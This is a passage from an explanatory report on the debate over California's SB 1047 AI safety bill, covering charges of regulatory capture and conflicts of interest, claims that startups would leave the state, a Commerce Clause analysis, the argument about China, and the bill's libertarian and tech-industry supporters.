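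The veto therefore did not protect developers from licensing, but signing the bill would not have either, because a state cannot overrule federal export controls. The episode does undermine the assumption that developers face less official discretion when there is no AI statute, because Anthropic and OpenAI had to deal with officials who had no published standards. Conner proposed a federal law with public rules, disclosure and review by the courts.

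Ball's remedy had changed by then. He and a co-author had already argued for regulating large AI companies instead of particular models or uses, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025). In his June 2026 essay, according to SmarterX, he proposed that government-certified independent auditors check each company against its own published safety framework. The proposal has much in common with the accredited auditors in SB 1047's June text. In 2024, though, Ball's main complaint about the audits had been that California would oversee them. He has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, as he announced on The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he now works for one of the companies he proposes to regulate.

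## Charges of regulatory capture and conflict of interest

Free-market critics often said SB 1047 would protect the biggest AI companies from competition. Some added that its sponsors stood to profit from it or were serving rich donors. Supporters answered that the bill's loudest opponents were investors protecting their stakes in AI companies.

### How rules can favour large companies

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it to suit themselves, for example by persuading the state to keep new competitors out, and economists call the result regulatory capture. A large company has a lot at stake in its industry's rules, so it sends lobbyists and offers its expertise to officials who need it. Its customers each have little to gain from getting involved, and some of its future competitors do not exist yet.

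The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that regulations often have two kinds of supporter. Baptists campaigned for bans on Sunday liquor sales because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers welcomed the bans because they closed the legal shops. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, applied this idea to AI in a 2023 essay. He cast people who feared AI as the Baptists, and chief executives who wanted regulation to shut out startups as the bootleggers.

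A rule can also favour large companies without anyone intending it, because some compliance costs are roughly fixed. If a safety protocol, an audit and lawyers cost $5 million a year, that is 0.5 percent of the computing bill for a developer that spends $1 billion on a model, but 5 percent for one that spends $100 million. SB 1047's main threshold exempted developers that spent less than $100 million, so the burden would have been proportionally heaviest for a young company just big enough to be covered. The fines would not have had this bias, since they were a percentage of the model's computing cost.

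Established companies also had a head start, because several had already written plans resembling the bill's safety and security protocol. In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) called its own plan a reasonable burden for a company able to train a covered model. But its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting the plan, and they found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. A new competitor would have had to do similar work while trying to catch up, although it could borrow from published plans. A startup could evidently write such a plan, since Anthropic's list of companies that had one included Magic, a startup far smaller than OpenAI or Google.

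### Did the bill serve the big closed-model companies?

The Chamber of Progress website quoted the group Freedom with AI, which described the bill as "a play for regulatory capture" by the large companies whose closed models led the field. The newsletter From the New World predicted that the bill would "permanently entrench large AI companies over startups". Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) expressed concern that the bill would strengthen the existing dominance of a few large companies in AI, though it did not allege a plot.

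In its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz argued that the perjury clause would increase market concentration because big companies had "armies of lawyers" and startups did not. The firm cited an article about the losses of OpenAI, which investors then valued at more than $80 billion, as evidence that even well-funded startups had little money left for lawyers.

The companies' recorded positions are the obvious test of the charge. The positions in the table come from Anthropic's letters, OpenAI's opposition letter (2024), a statement Microsoft gave KQED for *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, and Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, which cites an Assembly Judiciary Committee analysis.

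| Company | Leading models in 2024 | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed | Opposed, 21 August |
| Google | Closed | "Oppose unless amended", early July |
| Meta | Open-weight | "Concerns", early July |
| Microsoft | Mainly sold access to OpenAI's closed models | No position, but preferred federal law, August |
| Anthropic | Closed | Support only if amended, 23 July; benefits "likely outweigh" costs, 21 August |

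Some of the letters were harsher than these labels suggest. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google's warning that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. It also mentions a letter from Microsoft and treats the company as an opponent, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft told KQED.

Transformer found that every major AI company was either lobbying against the bill or belonged to a trade group that was, though members do not always agree with their trade groups. The Chamber of Progress, one of these groups, accused the bill of favouring the largest companies while itself representing some of them.

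Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, says that opposition from OpenAI, Meta and Google proved the capture charge "exactly wrong". Meta's opposition is weak evidence against the charge, which was that the bill would benefit closed-model companies, because Meta published its models' weights. In a June letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta complained about "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". The opposition of OpenAI and Google is better evidence, because they would have had little reason to oppose a bill that benefited them.

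Microsoft and OpenAI may have wanted regulation to protect them, but if so, SB 1047 was not the regulation they wanted. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in September 2023 that the company supported a federal licensing regime for AI (Smith (2023)). A licence would have been a much higher barrier to new competitors than anything in SB 1047's final text. OpenAI also asked for federal rules in its letter, and most of its objections would have disappeared if Congress had passed the same bill.

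A law can also help large companies that fought it. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, which big technology companies had lobbied to weaken. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, websites were more likely to drop small suppliers of web technology than large ones. The market became 17 percent more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained market share. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, but not in advertising. OpenAI's opposition therefore doesn't show whether SB 1047 would have hurt OpenAI's competitors more than OpenAI. That depends on what the bill required of each company. The critics' strongest argument concerned open-weight developers, who would have found the duties on modified copies much harder to meet.

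Anthropic did reshape the bill. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom on 21 August that the amended text was about halfway between the original and its own proposal. Most of its requests, such as abolishing the Frontier Model Division, reduced the burden on every covered developer. One request directly protected startups by proposing that fine-tuning should create a new covered model only if it cost at least $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. The legislature adopted the $10 million figure.

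Another of Anthropic's requests is harder to defend against the charge of capture. The company asked the legislature to delete the rule on uniform price schedules, which, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained, also barred developers and cluster operators from using pricing or access to stifle competition. Anthropic argued, correctly, that the rule was unrelated to catastrophes, and warned that it could have unintended effects on the market. The enrolled text did not contain it. Most free-market critics would have welcomed its removal because they dislike price regulation. But the rule was the part of the bill most plainly aimed at the market power of large companies, so it fits poorly with the claim that the bill was written for them.

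Anthropic also stood to gain an advantage over some of its rivals. It complained to Newsom that some companies had no safety plan and that others were vague about theirs. SB 1047 would have made them do what Anthropic was already doing at its own expense. A company can sincerely believe that everyone should take a precaution and still benefit when the law forces its competitors to pay for it. But these competitors were other developers of very expensive models, not the small startups the critics said they were defending.

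The charge that large AI companies were behind the bill is therefore unsupported. The weaker claim that the bill would have burdened a new challenger more than an established company is plausible. The obvious challenger in 2024 was Elon Musk's xAI, then about a year old, but Musk wanted California to pass the bill, according to the Reuters explainer *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated*.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

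In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that proposes the bill or helps draft it. One of SB 1047's three sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation led by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks. Pirate Wires (2024) reported on 19 July that Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company selling AI safety tools, which had launched publicly three days earlier. The article said these tools seemed "positioned to provide the type of auditing data the bill would require". Pirate Wires had its own connection to the technology industry, since its founder, Mike Solana, also worked for the venture capital firm Founders Fund.

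Gray Swan (2024) responded on 25 July that it took no position on SB 1047, was not and would not become a compliance auditor, and was not designing its products to satisfy the bill's audit requirements. It said Hendrycks had decided to divest his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict". Fortune (2024) reports that he also announced this on X. He did so within a week of the article and about a month before the legislature's final votes.

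Astral Codex Ten puts Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan at about $20 million and says that he gave it away. This figure comes from a friendly account that relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, and shares in a newly launched private company are hard to value. Gray Swan gave no figure and did not say who would receive the shares.

Hendrycks had a real conflict of interest until he gave up his stake in Gray Swan. The company's denial was mostly about audits, but SB 1047 also required developers to test their models and add safeguards, and some of them might have bought tools for this from Gray Swan. However, the timing does not support the suspicion that he backed the bill to create a market for audits. The Assembly committee proposed the mandatory outside audits in June, four months after Wiener introduced the bill, and they would not have begun until 2028. Pirate Wires was right to report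 the stake, and divesting was the right response.

Hendrycks also advised xAI, which expected to train models large enough for the bill to cover. He told TIME that he held no equity in the company and took a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest.

### The sponsors' donors

Critics also attacked the Center for AI Safety's funding. Pirate Wires reported that it had received around $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose main donor was Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. From the New World named Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as funders of the movement behind the bill. It gave no amounts, but FTX's bankruptcy lawyers said in 2023 that the exchange had paid the center $6.5 million in 2022. After the August amendments, From the New World wrote that the bill "serves only AI Doom's billionaire donors".

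The newsletter did not explain how the bill would serve the donors, except by promoting their belief that AI might cause human extinction. Their funding is a reason to ask whether a few rich people have too much influence over public debate, but it isn't regulatory capture in Stigler's sense, because donors who pay for a cause they believe in are not buying protection from competitors.

The newsletter did not mention that both men had invested in Anthropic, Moskovitz in 2021 and Bankman-Fried in 2022, which was a better reason for suspicion. If SB 1047 had favoured Anthropic, Moskovitz might have profited from a bill that his philanthropy had indirectly helped to promote. But Anthropic refused to support the bill until the legislature weakened it, and by then FTX's bankruptcy administrators had sold the exchange's Anthropic shares.

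The attack also left out the other two sponsors. Encode Justice was a youth organisation, and Economic Security California Action was a progressive group interested in sharing the benefits of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, that group's main contribution was the idea for CalCompute, the public computing cluster, which had little to do with extinction.

Pirate Wires reported that a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm said the center had created the arm "partially" because Wiener had contacted them. Critics could take this as a sign that the senator and the bill's sponsor were unusually close, but it also suggests that he sought out experts rather than simply introducing a bill that lobbyists had handed him.

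### What the opponents owned

Andreessen Horowitz disclosed its main interest at the start of its letter to Wiener. It said that it had over $35 billion in committed capital and that its funds had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, which it did not name. According to Transformer, both a16z and Y Combinator owned stakes in OpenAI, so two of the investors campaigning on behalf of "little tech" were part-owners of the most prominent closed-model company. Andreessen Horowitz had also invested in xAI that May, so it owned shares in companies on both sides of the dispute.

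Ghaffary (2024) reported on the day of the Assembly vote that OpenAI, Y Combinator and a16z all had registered lobbyists working on the bill. California's lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on but do not divide its spending among them, so how much they spent on this one is hard to say. According to Lovely and his co-author, a16z had hired one of Governor Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. This was legal and common, but it gave the firm access that few startups could afford.

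Astral Codex Ten also points to Ron Conway, an investor who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall election and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. The blog calls Conway's motives unclear, since his AI investments were not unusually large. It offers no evidence that the donation influenced the veto.

The most serious complaint about disclosure concerned Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor whose article in *Fortune* claimed that the bill's kill switch would devastate open-source AI. Lovely and his co-author pointed out that the article did not disclose a16z's investment in World Labs, Li's new AI company, which was worth about $1 billion. World Labs confirmed the investment in September, when it announced its funding. Members of Congress had cited the article in their letter to Newsom, and Pelosi had also cited Li. Because they presented her as an independent academic expert, readers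 should have known about the investment.

Andreessen Horowitz's investment in World Labs doesn't mean the firm told Fei-Fei Li what to write about the bill. She was a professor with her own reasons to care about open research, although she had also worked as chief AI scientist at Google Cloud. World Labs had no obvious prospect of spending $100 million on computing for one model, so the bill was unlikely to cover it directly.

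Other academic critics had business interests that the press did report. The Markup identified Ion Stoica as a co-founder of Databricks, which sells AI software and has released open models. KQED quoted Andrew Ng's complaint that founders would have to hire lawyers, auditors and consultants instead of building products, and noted that he ran an investment fund for AI startups.

### What a financial interest shows about an argument

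A financial interest matters most when people ask us to take their word for something. In its August letter, a16z claimed "keen insight" into the technology from its work with founders, and stated that even early-stage AI startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training. Few outsiders could check this, and the firm had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Anthropic's assurance that the compliance burden was feasible is likewise better evidence of what Anthropic could manage than of what a company with fewer staff could.

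A conflict of interest matters much less when anyone can check the argument. The free-market coalition warned that cheaper computing would let a later rival escape the law, which follows from the bill's thresholds no matter who paid for the letter. Y Combinator's claim about jail was false under the definition of perjury, regardless of its stakes in startups.

An investment may also result from an opinion rather than cause it. Hendrycks had warned about dangerous AI before Gray Swan launched, and someone with that worry might naturally start a safety company. An investor who believes in open-source software will tend to buy shares in companies that make it. In both cases the money gives the person a reason not to change their mind later. That is a good argument for disclosure, but it does not show that the original belief was insincere.

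Speculation about motives also has no limit. Astral Codex Ten speculated that Pelosi opposed the bill because of her AI investments, or because Wiener might run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. It called these ideas conspiratorial and gave no evidence for either. Neither idea addresses Pelosi's stated objection that the bill was "ill informed".

### Political money since the veto

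The sums grew much larger after 2024. In August 2025 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reported the launch of Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC, which is a political committee that can spend without limit on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its first backers came mainly from venture capital and OpenAI's leadership, and included a16z, Conway, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. The center, which was not a neutral source, attributed the committee to "Big Tech". Meta set up a separate committee for California elections the same month.

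In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This makes the capture charge more serious than it was in 2024, when no large AI company was spending on that scale to elect supporters of regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would hurt startups. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff 2025) reports that Sacks and OpenAI's Jason Kwon, who had signed the company's letter against SB 1047, both suggested that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaire backers.

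Free-market critics can fairly ask why a company would pay to elect people who want to regulate it. But Leading the Future's donors also had a financial interest in the outcome, and their committee started with commitments five times as large. The companies' positions were changing too. Mission Local reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had responded to the Hugging Face attack by calling for a stronger SB 53, and that Wiener's campaign for Pelosi's seat had benefited from hundreds of thousands of dollars from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. The money is poor evidence that he wrote SB 1047 to please the companies, since it came from their staff and OpenAI had opposed the bill, but it does give voters a reason to watch how he treats both companies.

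## The claim that startups and investment would leave California

Y Combinator predicted in its June 2024 letter that SB 1047 would create "a massive incentive to move this innovation out of California", because companies elsewhere would not face the burden. Fortune quotes an a16z open letter that warned of a chilling effect on AI investment, expansion and small business. In ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, Gregor Hofer, who runs two speech technology companies, said compliance costs could deter both startups and established firms from doing advanced research in the state.

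By August the forecast had become more definite. *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a report by the consultancy Encina Advisors, concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI industries would close or move away. CalChamber, the state's main business lobby and an opponent of the bill, publicised this conclusion in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024). But the report did not estimate how many companies or jobs California would lose. It also relied on a16z's June interview for its claim that startups could not be sure of escaping the bill, so it is hardly independent evidence.

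OpenAI had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices, according to an unnamed person quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Says California's Controversial AI Bill Will Hurt Innovation*. In September, an *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto listed 228 signatories. One of them, Jeffrey Quesnelle of the open-model developer Nous Research, wrote that his company had begun moving its corporate offices out of California because of the bill.

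Leaving California would not have solved the problem many of these founders described. Several wrote that they depended on open models from larger companies, and if Meta stopped publishing its weights because of SB 1047, a startup in Texas would lose them too.

### A small loss and the state budget

The free-market coalition, which included the International Center for Law & Economics, added that "even a marginal shift" of startups to other states could damage the finances of California, which had a budget deficit and relied heavily on capital gains taxes. NVCA (2024) made the same argument about "even a slight migration", and NVCA's *Request for Veto* (2024) to Newsom repeated the warning about state revenue.

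California does depend on capital gains taxes. It taxes gains at the same rates as wages, so its revenue rises when founders, employees and investors sell shares at a profit and falls when markets do. Encina Advisors cited a state estimate of $17.6 billion in capital gains taxes for 2023, up from $7.6 billion ten years earlier. Encina called this a 32 percent increase, but it is about 132 percent.

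A marginal shift would not necessarily do much damage. If AI companies generated a tenth of the $17.6 billion and a twentieth of that left the state, California would lose $88 million a year from a general budget of more than $200 billion. The tax also depends on where the shareholder lives, not where the company is based. If a startup moved its headquarters to Austin but its founders stayed in Palo Alto, California would still tax their gains.

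California could lose more if one very successful company left with its staff. If they would have made $10 billion in taxable gains, the state could lose more than $1 billion in tax revenue. But few startups become that valuable, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will.

Encina Advisors also estimated that one "AI-related industry" paid $1.86 billion in state income taxes in 2023. That figure covers all 111,259 Californians working in physical, engineering and life sciences research, a broad category that included OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies together employed only a few thousand people at the time.

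NVCA's own figures suggest that few startups had a direct reason to leave. NVCA counted more than 4,200 Californian AI startups that had raised $159 billion since 2020, an average of about $38 million each. A few giants raised much of that total, so the typical startup had raised far less and could not have spent $100 million on computing for one model.

### Would moving have avoided the bill?

Wiener called the relocation claim false in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters, "the same way that California's data privacy laws work", so a laboratory could avoid the bill only by giving up business in the world's fifth largest economy.

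The bill did not contain this rule. In the enrolled text, neither the definition of a developer nor the list of duties mentioned California. The definition of critical infrastructure referred to harm "in the state", but that did not limit who had to comply. The June version, printed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, had the same omission. By contrast, California's privacy law, to which Wiener compared the bill, expressly applies to companies that do business in the state.

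Andreessen Horowitz concluded that the bill exceeded California's power, because a state may legislate only for its own territory. It also concluded that the bill would not regulate developers outside California at all, so companies could avoid it by moving. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, because moving would work only if the bill did not apply outside California, and in that case the bill would not reach beyond the state's territory.

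The letter presents both conclusions as true, although a lawyer could offer them as alternatives. Courts presume that a state law applies only within the state unless the legislature says otherwise, so a judge might have read the bill's silence narrowly to avoid a constitutional problem. The table shows what each reading would have meant for a company that left California.

| Reading of the bill | Company moves but still sells in California | Company moves and stops selling in California |
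|---|---|---|
| Literal: every developer of a covered model | Covered | Covered, but open to constitutional challenge |
| Wiener's: every developer doing business in California | Covered | Not covered |
| Narrow: only conduct inside California | Probably covered when it releases a model there; duties before training are doubtful | Not covered |

The narrow reading gives the relocation argument some support. A developer in Texas might have argued in court that California could not punish it for lacking a safety protocol when it trained its model, because the training took place in Texas. The release ban would have been harder to challenge, since offering a model to Californians is conduct in California.

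To be sure of escaping SB 1047, a company therefore had to give up its Californian customers as well as its offices. About one in nine Americans lives in the state. If a company earned $1 billion a year nationwide and a ninth of it came from California, withdrawing would cost it about $111 million in annual revenue. That is far more than the few million dollars it would save on audits and lawyers, though withdrawing might make sense for a company that expected a ruinous lawsuit. Such a company could also keep one risky model out of California and continue selling its others there.

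Developers of open models had a better chance of avoiding the bill. A Texas company that gave away its model's weights and had no customers or staff in California could argue that it did no business there, even if Californians downloaded the model. But the bill would not have applied to such a company anyway unless it spent more than $100 million on training.

### The Commerce Clause objection

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce even where Congress has not legislated, a rule known as the dormant Commerce Clause. They apply it especially strictly to laws that favour local businesses over outsiders. SB 1047 did not favour local businesses, so a16z relied on a less strict test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970).

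In that case, Arizona ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state instead of sending them to its packing plant in California, about 30 miles away. Arizona wanted the boxes to show where the fruit came from. To comply, the grower would have had to build a plant costing about $200,000. The Supreme Court ruled in the grower's favour. Under *Pike*, a law that treats everyone equally is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

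The Court returned to the test in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, although almost all the pork eaten in the state came from elsewhere. The producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms in other states. All nine justices rejected a rule that would strike down nearly every state law with that effect. The producers also lost under *Pike*, by five votes to four.

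Andreessen Horowitz cited *Ross* as proof that a majority of the Court still accepted *Pike*. Six justices did, but the firm did not mention that California had won the case. It also called the bill's benefits to California "essentially nil", arguing that existing criminal law already covered the main dangers. A judge would have been unlikely to agree that a further precaution against mass deaths had no value. The *Pike* claim would probably have failed for a developer selling its model in California, who would have been in much the same position as a farmer selling pork there.

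The objection was stronger for a developer with no connection to California. The state's pork law applied to sales in California, while SB 1047 imposed duties before training began, even if the developer never offered the model to a Californian. In *Ross*, the Court distinguished the pork law from an older Illinois statute that had directly regulated transactions wholly outside Illinois. SB 1047, read literally, had the same fault as the Illinois statute. A judge could have fixed it by adopting Wiener's reading, or the legislature could have added the words "doing business in California".

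A successful challenge of this kind would have helped few of the leading AI companies in 2024, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had their headquarters in California.

### The evidence offered in 2024

Andreessen Horowitz named Apple, HP and Tesla as companies that had moved their headquarters or built major facilities elsewhere, as evidence that the threat of departure was real. Apple had announced a campus for 3,000 employees in North Carolina but kept its headquarters in California. The company that moved to Houston was Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a separate business from HP. The headline Andreessen Horowitz cited attributed that move to cutting costs and recruiting staff. Tesla did move its headquarters to Texas in 2021, but it opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto two years later.

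These cases show that large technology companies can leave California, or at least grow elsewhere. Wiener was too quick to dismiss that possibility when he wrote that "Miami and Austin are not a thing". But the cases provide little evidence about whether a safety law would make an AI laboratory leave.

The firm also cited figures from CompTIA, a technology trade association. California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, and San Francisco and San Jose lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. But these were years of heavy layoffs at companies such as Meta and Google, and the figures covered the whole technology industry.

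To show how much California could lose, Encina Advisors reported that Bay Area AI startups received $27.4 billion in 2023, or 52.6 percent of the world's AI startup funding. But investors had put that money into a region that a16z described as hostile to business.

Wiener cited California's 2018 privacy law as a counterexample. He said people always predict that regulation will drive companies out of the state, and "it never works out that way". The technology industry did not leave over the privacy law, even though a 2019 assessment prepared for the state's Attorney General estimated that businesses might spend up to $55 billion on initial compliance.

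But the privacy law was an easy test, because it expressly applied to companies wherever they moved and did not stop them from releasing a product. Wiener's "never" also doesn't account for companies founded elsewhere, which a count of departures would miss.

In CalMatters' *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, gave a better reason to doubt the forecast. He argued that startups are far more likely to succeed in Silicon Valley than anywhere else in the country. Founders go there for the investors, experienced engineers and potential customers. A modest new cost will not outweigh those advantages, though they could shrink if enough companies left for any reason.

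Rob Leclerc, an investor who signed the *Open Letter*, pointed out that an industry can move, as film-makers did when they left New York for Hollywood to escape a monopoly. Thomas Edison's patent trust did help push them west, but California also offered sunshine and cheap land, and distance made the patents harder to enforce. Moving away would not have helped an AI company avoid SB 1047 if it still sold its model to Californians online.

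a16z's best evidence that companies will withhold products from a large market came from Europe. In the summer of 2024, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama model in the European Union, and Apple said it might delay AI features there. Apple blamed a competition law, and Meta's dispute with regulators was mainly about privacy, so neither was reacting to a safety law like SB 1047. Apple brought its main AI features to European iPhones in spring 2025, but Meta's licence for Llama 4, released that April, still barred European companies from using its multimodal models. California might likewise have lost access to some models, which would have hurt the startups using them, but withholding a model from the state is different from moving a company out of it.

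### Investment after the veto

Newsom's veto meant that nobody could test the forecast directly, but one investment made while the bill was on his desk is some evidence against it. In early September 2024, Safe Superintelligence, a new laboratory with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, announced that it had raised $1 billion from investors including a16z. The investors may have expected a veto, or thought the company could carry on in Tel Aviv, but they were willing to fund a startup in California that might one day train a covered model.

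California's share of AI investment then grew. The data company Crunchbase, which also supplied the 2023 figures, counted about $202 billion of AI funding worldwide in 2025, of which about $122 billion, or 60 percent, went to the Bay Area. That July, while the legislature was considering SB 53, a16z led a $2 billion investment in Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco company less than a year old.

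SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The next month Anthropic raised $30 billion and OpenAI announced commitments of $110 billion, and both stayed in San Francisco. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had told California's Attorney General that the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued it.

Funding totals are a poor guide to where people start companies, because a few investments account for so much of the money. In 2023 the Bay Area received more than half the world's AI funding but, according to Encina Advisors, only 16.6 percent of the deals. New founders could be settling elsewhere while investment in OpenAI and Anthropic kept the region's total rising.

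SB 53 is also a much lighter law than SB 1047. It mainly requires the largest developers to disclose information, so it cannot show how investors would have reacted to a ban on unreasonably risky releases. Moving to another state has become less useful too, since New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

Taxes further complicate the comparison. A proposed ballot measure called for a one-time tax of 5 percent on the wealth of billionaires who lived in California on 1 January 2026, the day SB 53 took effect. Several rich technology investors moved themselves or their businesses out of the state around that time, and the proposed tax is a much more obvious motive than AI regulation.

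The AI boom confirmed that California's budget depends on the industry. In November 2025 the state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office attributed strong income tax receipts largely to investors' enthusiasm about AI, and warned that the stock market might be overheated. A fall in AI share prices would reduce state revenue far more than the departure of a few startups would.

Events under SB 53 do not support the prediction that startups and investment would leave California. SB 1047 might still have discouraged some founders from training large models in the state, but that effect would be too small to see in investment totals this large.

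### Losing ground to China

Some opponents warned that the bill would help China. Transformer reported that a16z claimed on its campaign website that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". In its August letter, a16z argued that this was the worst time to burden American companies because Chinese ones were catching up quickly. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, OpenAI argued in its letter that federal rules would protect America's lead over rivals such as China.

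The a16z letter also listed China among the places to which California might lose developers. This was far-fetched. A developer that thought SB 1047 too strict would hardly have moved to China, which since August 2023 has required companies to register generative AI services and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public.

The more plausible danger was that the bill would slow American companies while their Chinese rivals carried on. Under Wiener's reading, the bill would have covered a Chinese developer that did business in California, but the state would have struggled to enforce a judgment against a company with no staff or property there. The best-known Chinese models of 2025 also used too little computing power to be covered. In practice, the duties would have fallen almost entirely on American companies.

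How much this mattered depends on the length of the delay. The leading American laboratories had already promised to test their models before release, so writing a protocol and hiring an auditor would probably not have delayed them by many weeks. Chinese developers had more serious obstacles. In 2024 the founder of DeepSeek said that his company's problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China, not a lack of money.

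The veto of SB 1047 did not stop China from narrowing the American lead in AI. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, less than four months after the veto. The lead might have shrunk more if the bill had become law.

Part of SB 1047 would have helped protect America's lead over China in AI by requiring developers to defend their models against "advanced persistent threats", a term that usually refers to hackers working for governments. A foreign laboratory that stole an American model's weights would get, almost for nothing, the results of a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The critics who warned about China rarely mentioned this requirement.

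The release ban is harder to defend against the China argument. Suppose an American company had to withhold a model because it could help terrorists, and a Chinese company published an equally dangerous one six months later. The American company would have lost sales and the danger would have arrived anyway. But governments and infrastructure operators would have gained six months to prepare, if someone told them what the first model could do.

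NVCA worried that the bill would also stop Californian companies from building the tools needed to defend against dangerous foreign models. The ban could have had that effect, because a model that finds software weaknesses for engineers to fix can also find them for an attacker. A developer would have had to persuade a court that its safeguards made the risk reasonable. The bill's exception for federal contracts might have allowed the Pentagon to use such a model, but not a hospital or a power company.

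## Supporters with libertarian leanings or in the tech industry

Some people who shared the critics' dislike of regulation still supported SB 1047, as did some employees of the companies it would have covered. Aidan McLau of the startup Topology AI, who described himself as a "capabilities researcher, accelerationist, libertarian, and ai founder", endorsed the bill in August 2024. He argued that society requires seat belts and driving licences so that it doesn't have to ban cars, and that light, early rules would likewise let AI develop fastest. He promised to be the first to object if California later proposed more intrusive rules.

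In a round-up of reactions to the bill, Mowshowitz quoted McLau and Justin Harvey, a company co-founder who hated regulation and distrusted the government's competence but still thought the bill was a reasonable first step. Mowshowitz concluded that the online debate had always been between "libertarians and more extreme libertarians". That may be true of the founders and programmers he quoted, but one of the bill's three sponsors was a progressive group.

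### Musk, the bloggers and the employees

On 26 August, Elon Musk wrote that the bill was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass it. His reason, quoted in Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill*, was that he had wanted AI regulation for over 20 years, "just as we regulate any product/technology that is a potential risk". He added that he was only being consistent, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he's backing California's controversial AI bill* (2024). This is an ordinary argument for product safety rules and isn't particularly libertarian.

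Adam Thierer mocked Musk for spending a decade evading the regulators of self-driving cars, and for hiring AI engineers while calling AI a threat to humanity. But a developer can consistently want rules for everyone while refusing to be the only one to stop. Thierer also feared that Musk's endorsement of the bill would make it easier for Trump's supporters to back extreme AI regulation. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz joked that Musk had left California and was now supporting a bill that would hurt the state, though Musk's company xAI was still there.

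Scott Alexander, the doctor who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* that he began with such a low opinion of California's legislature that if it declared the sky blue, he would start to wonder whether it was green. He came to support the spring version of the bill after reading Mowshowitz's analysis. The perjury clause did not alarm him, because he certified medical leave forms under penalty of perjury and nobody jailed him for a wrong diagnosis.

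Alexander accepted some objections. Under the spring text, developers could not begin training if an unreasonable risk remained, and he did not see how they could know that before the model existed. He also took seriously the writer Richard Hanania's argument that courts had gradually stretched the Civil Rights Act far beyond its original meaning. He thought SB 1047 could turn out excellent or terrible depending on who interpreted it. He offered bets that, if the bill passed, no big AI company would leave California, Meta would not stop publishing its models in the near term, and compliance would not take a large share of companies' budgets. Because the bill was vetoed, the bets were never settled.

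Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just finished two years' leave at OpenAI, disagreed with the company's opposition to the bill. He wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that the bill did remarkably little for something so fiercely disputed. He told Democrats that this was a familiar kind of fight, with most of the public and hundreds of scientists on one side and people with money at stake on the other. He did not defend the bill as a supporter of free markets.

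It is less clear whether Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, supported the bill. Coinspeaker's *Elon Musk Backs Controversial California AI Safety Bill amid Tech Industry Debate* reports that he replied to Musk by asking what evidence there was that the bill would restrict open weights. He thought a charitable reading of the bill was that it would require safety tests and keep dangerous models from being released. Bitbank's *イーロン・マスク氏とVitalik氏、米AI規制法案を支持*, a Japanese summary of the exchange, counts him as a supporter and says he liked the bill's separate category of critical harm. Neither article quotes him endorsing the bill as plainly as Musk did.

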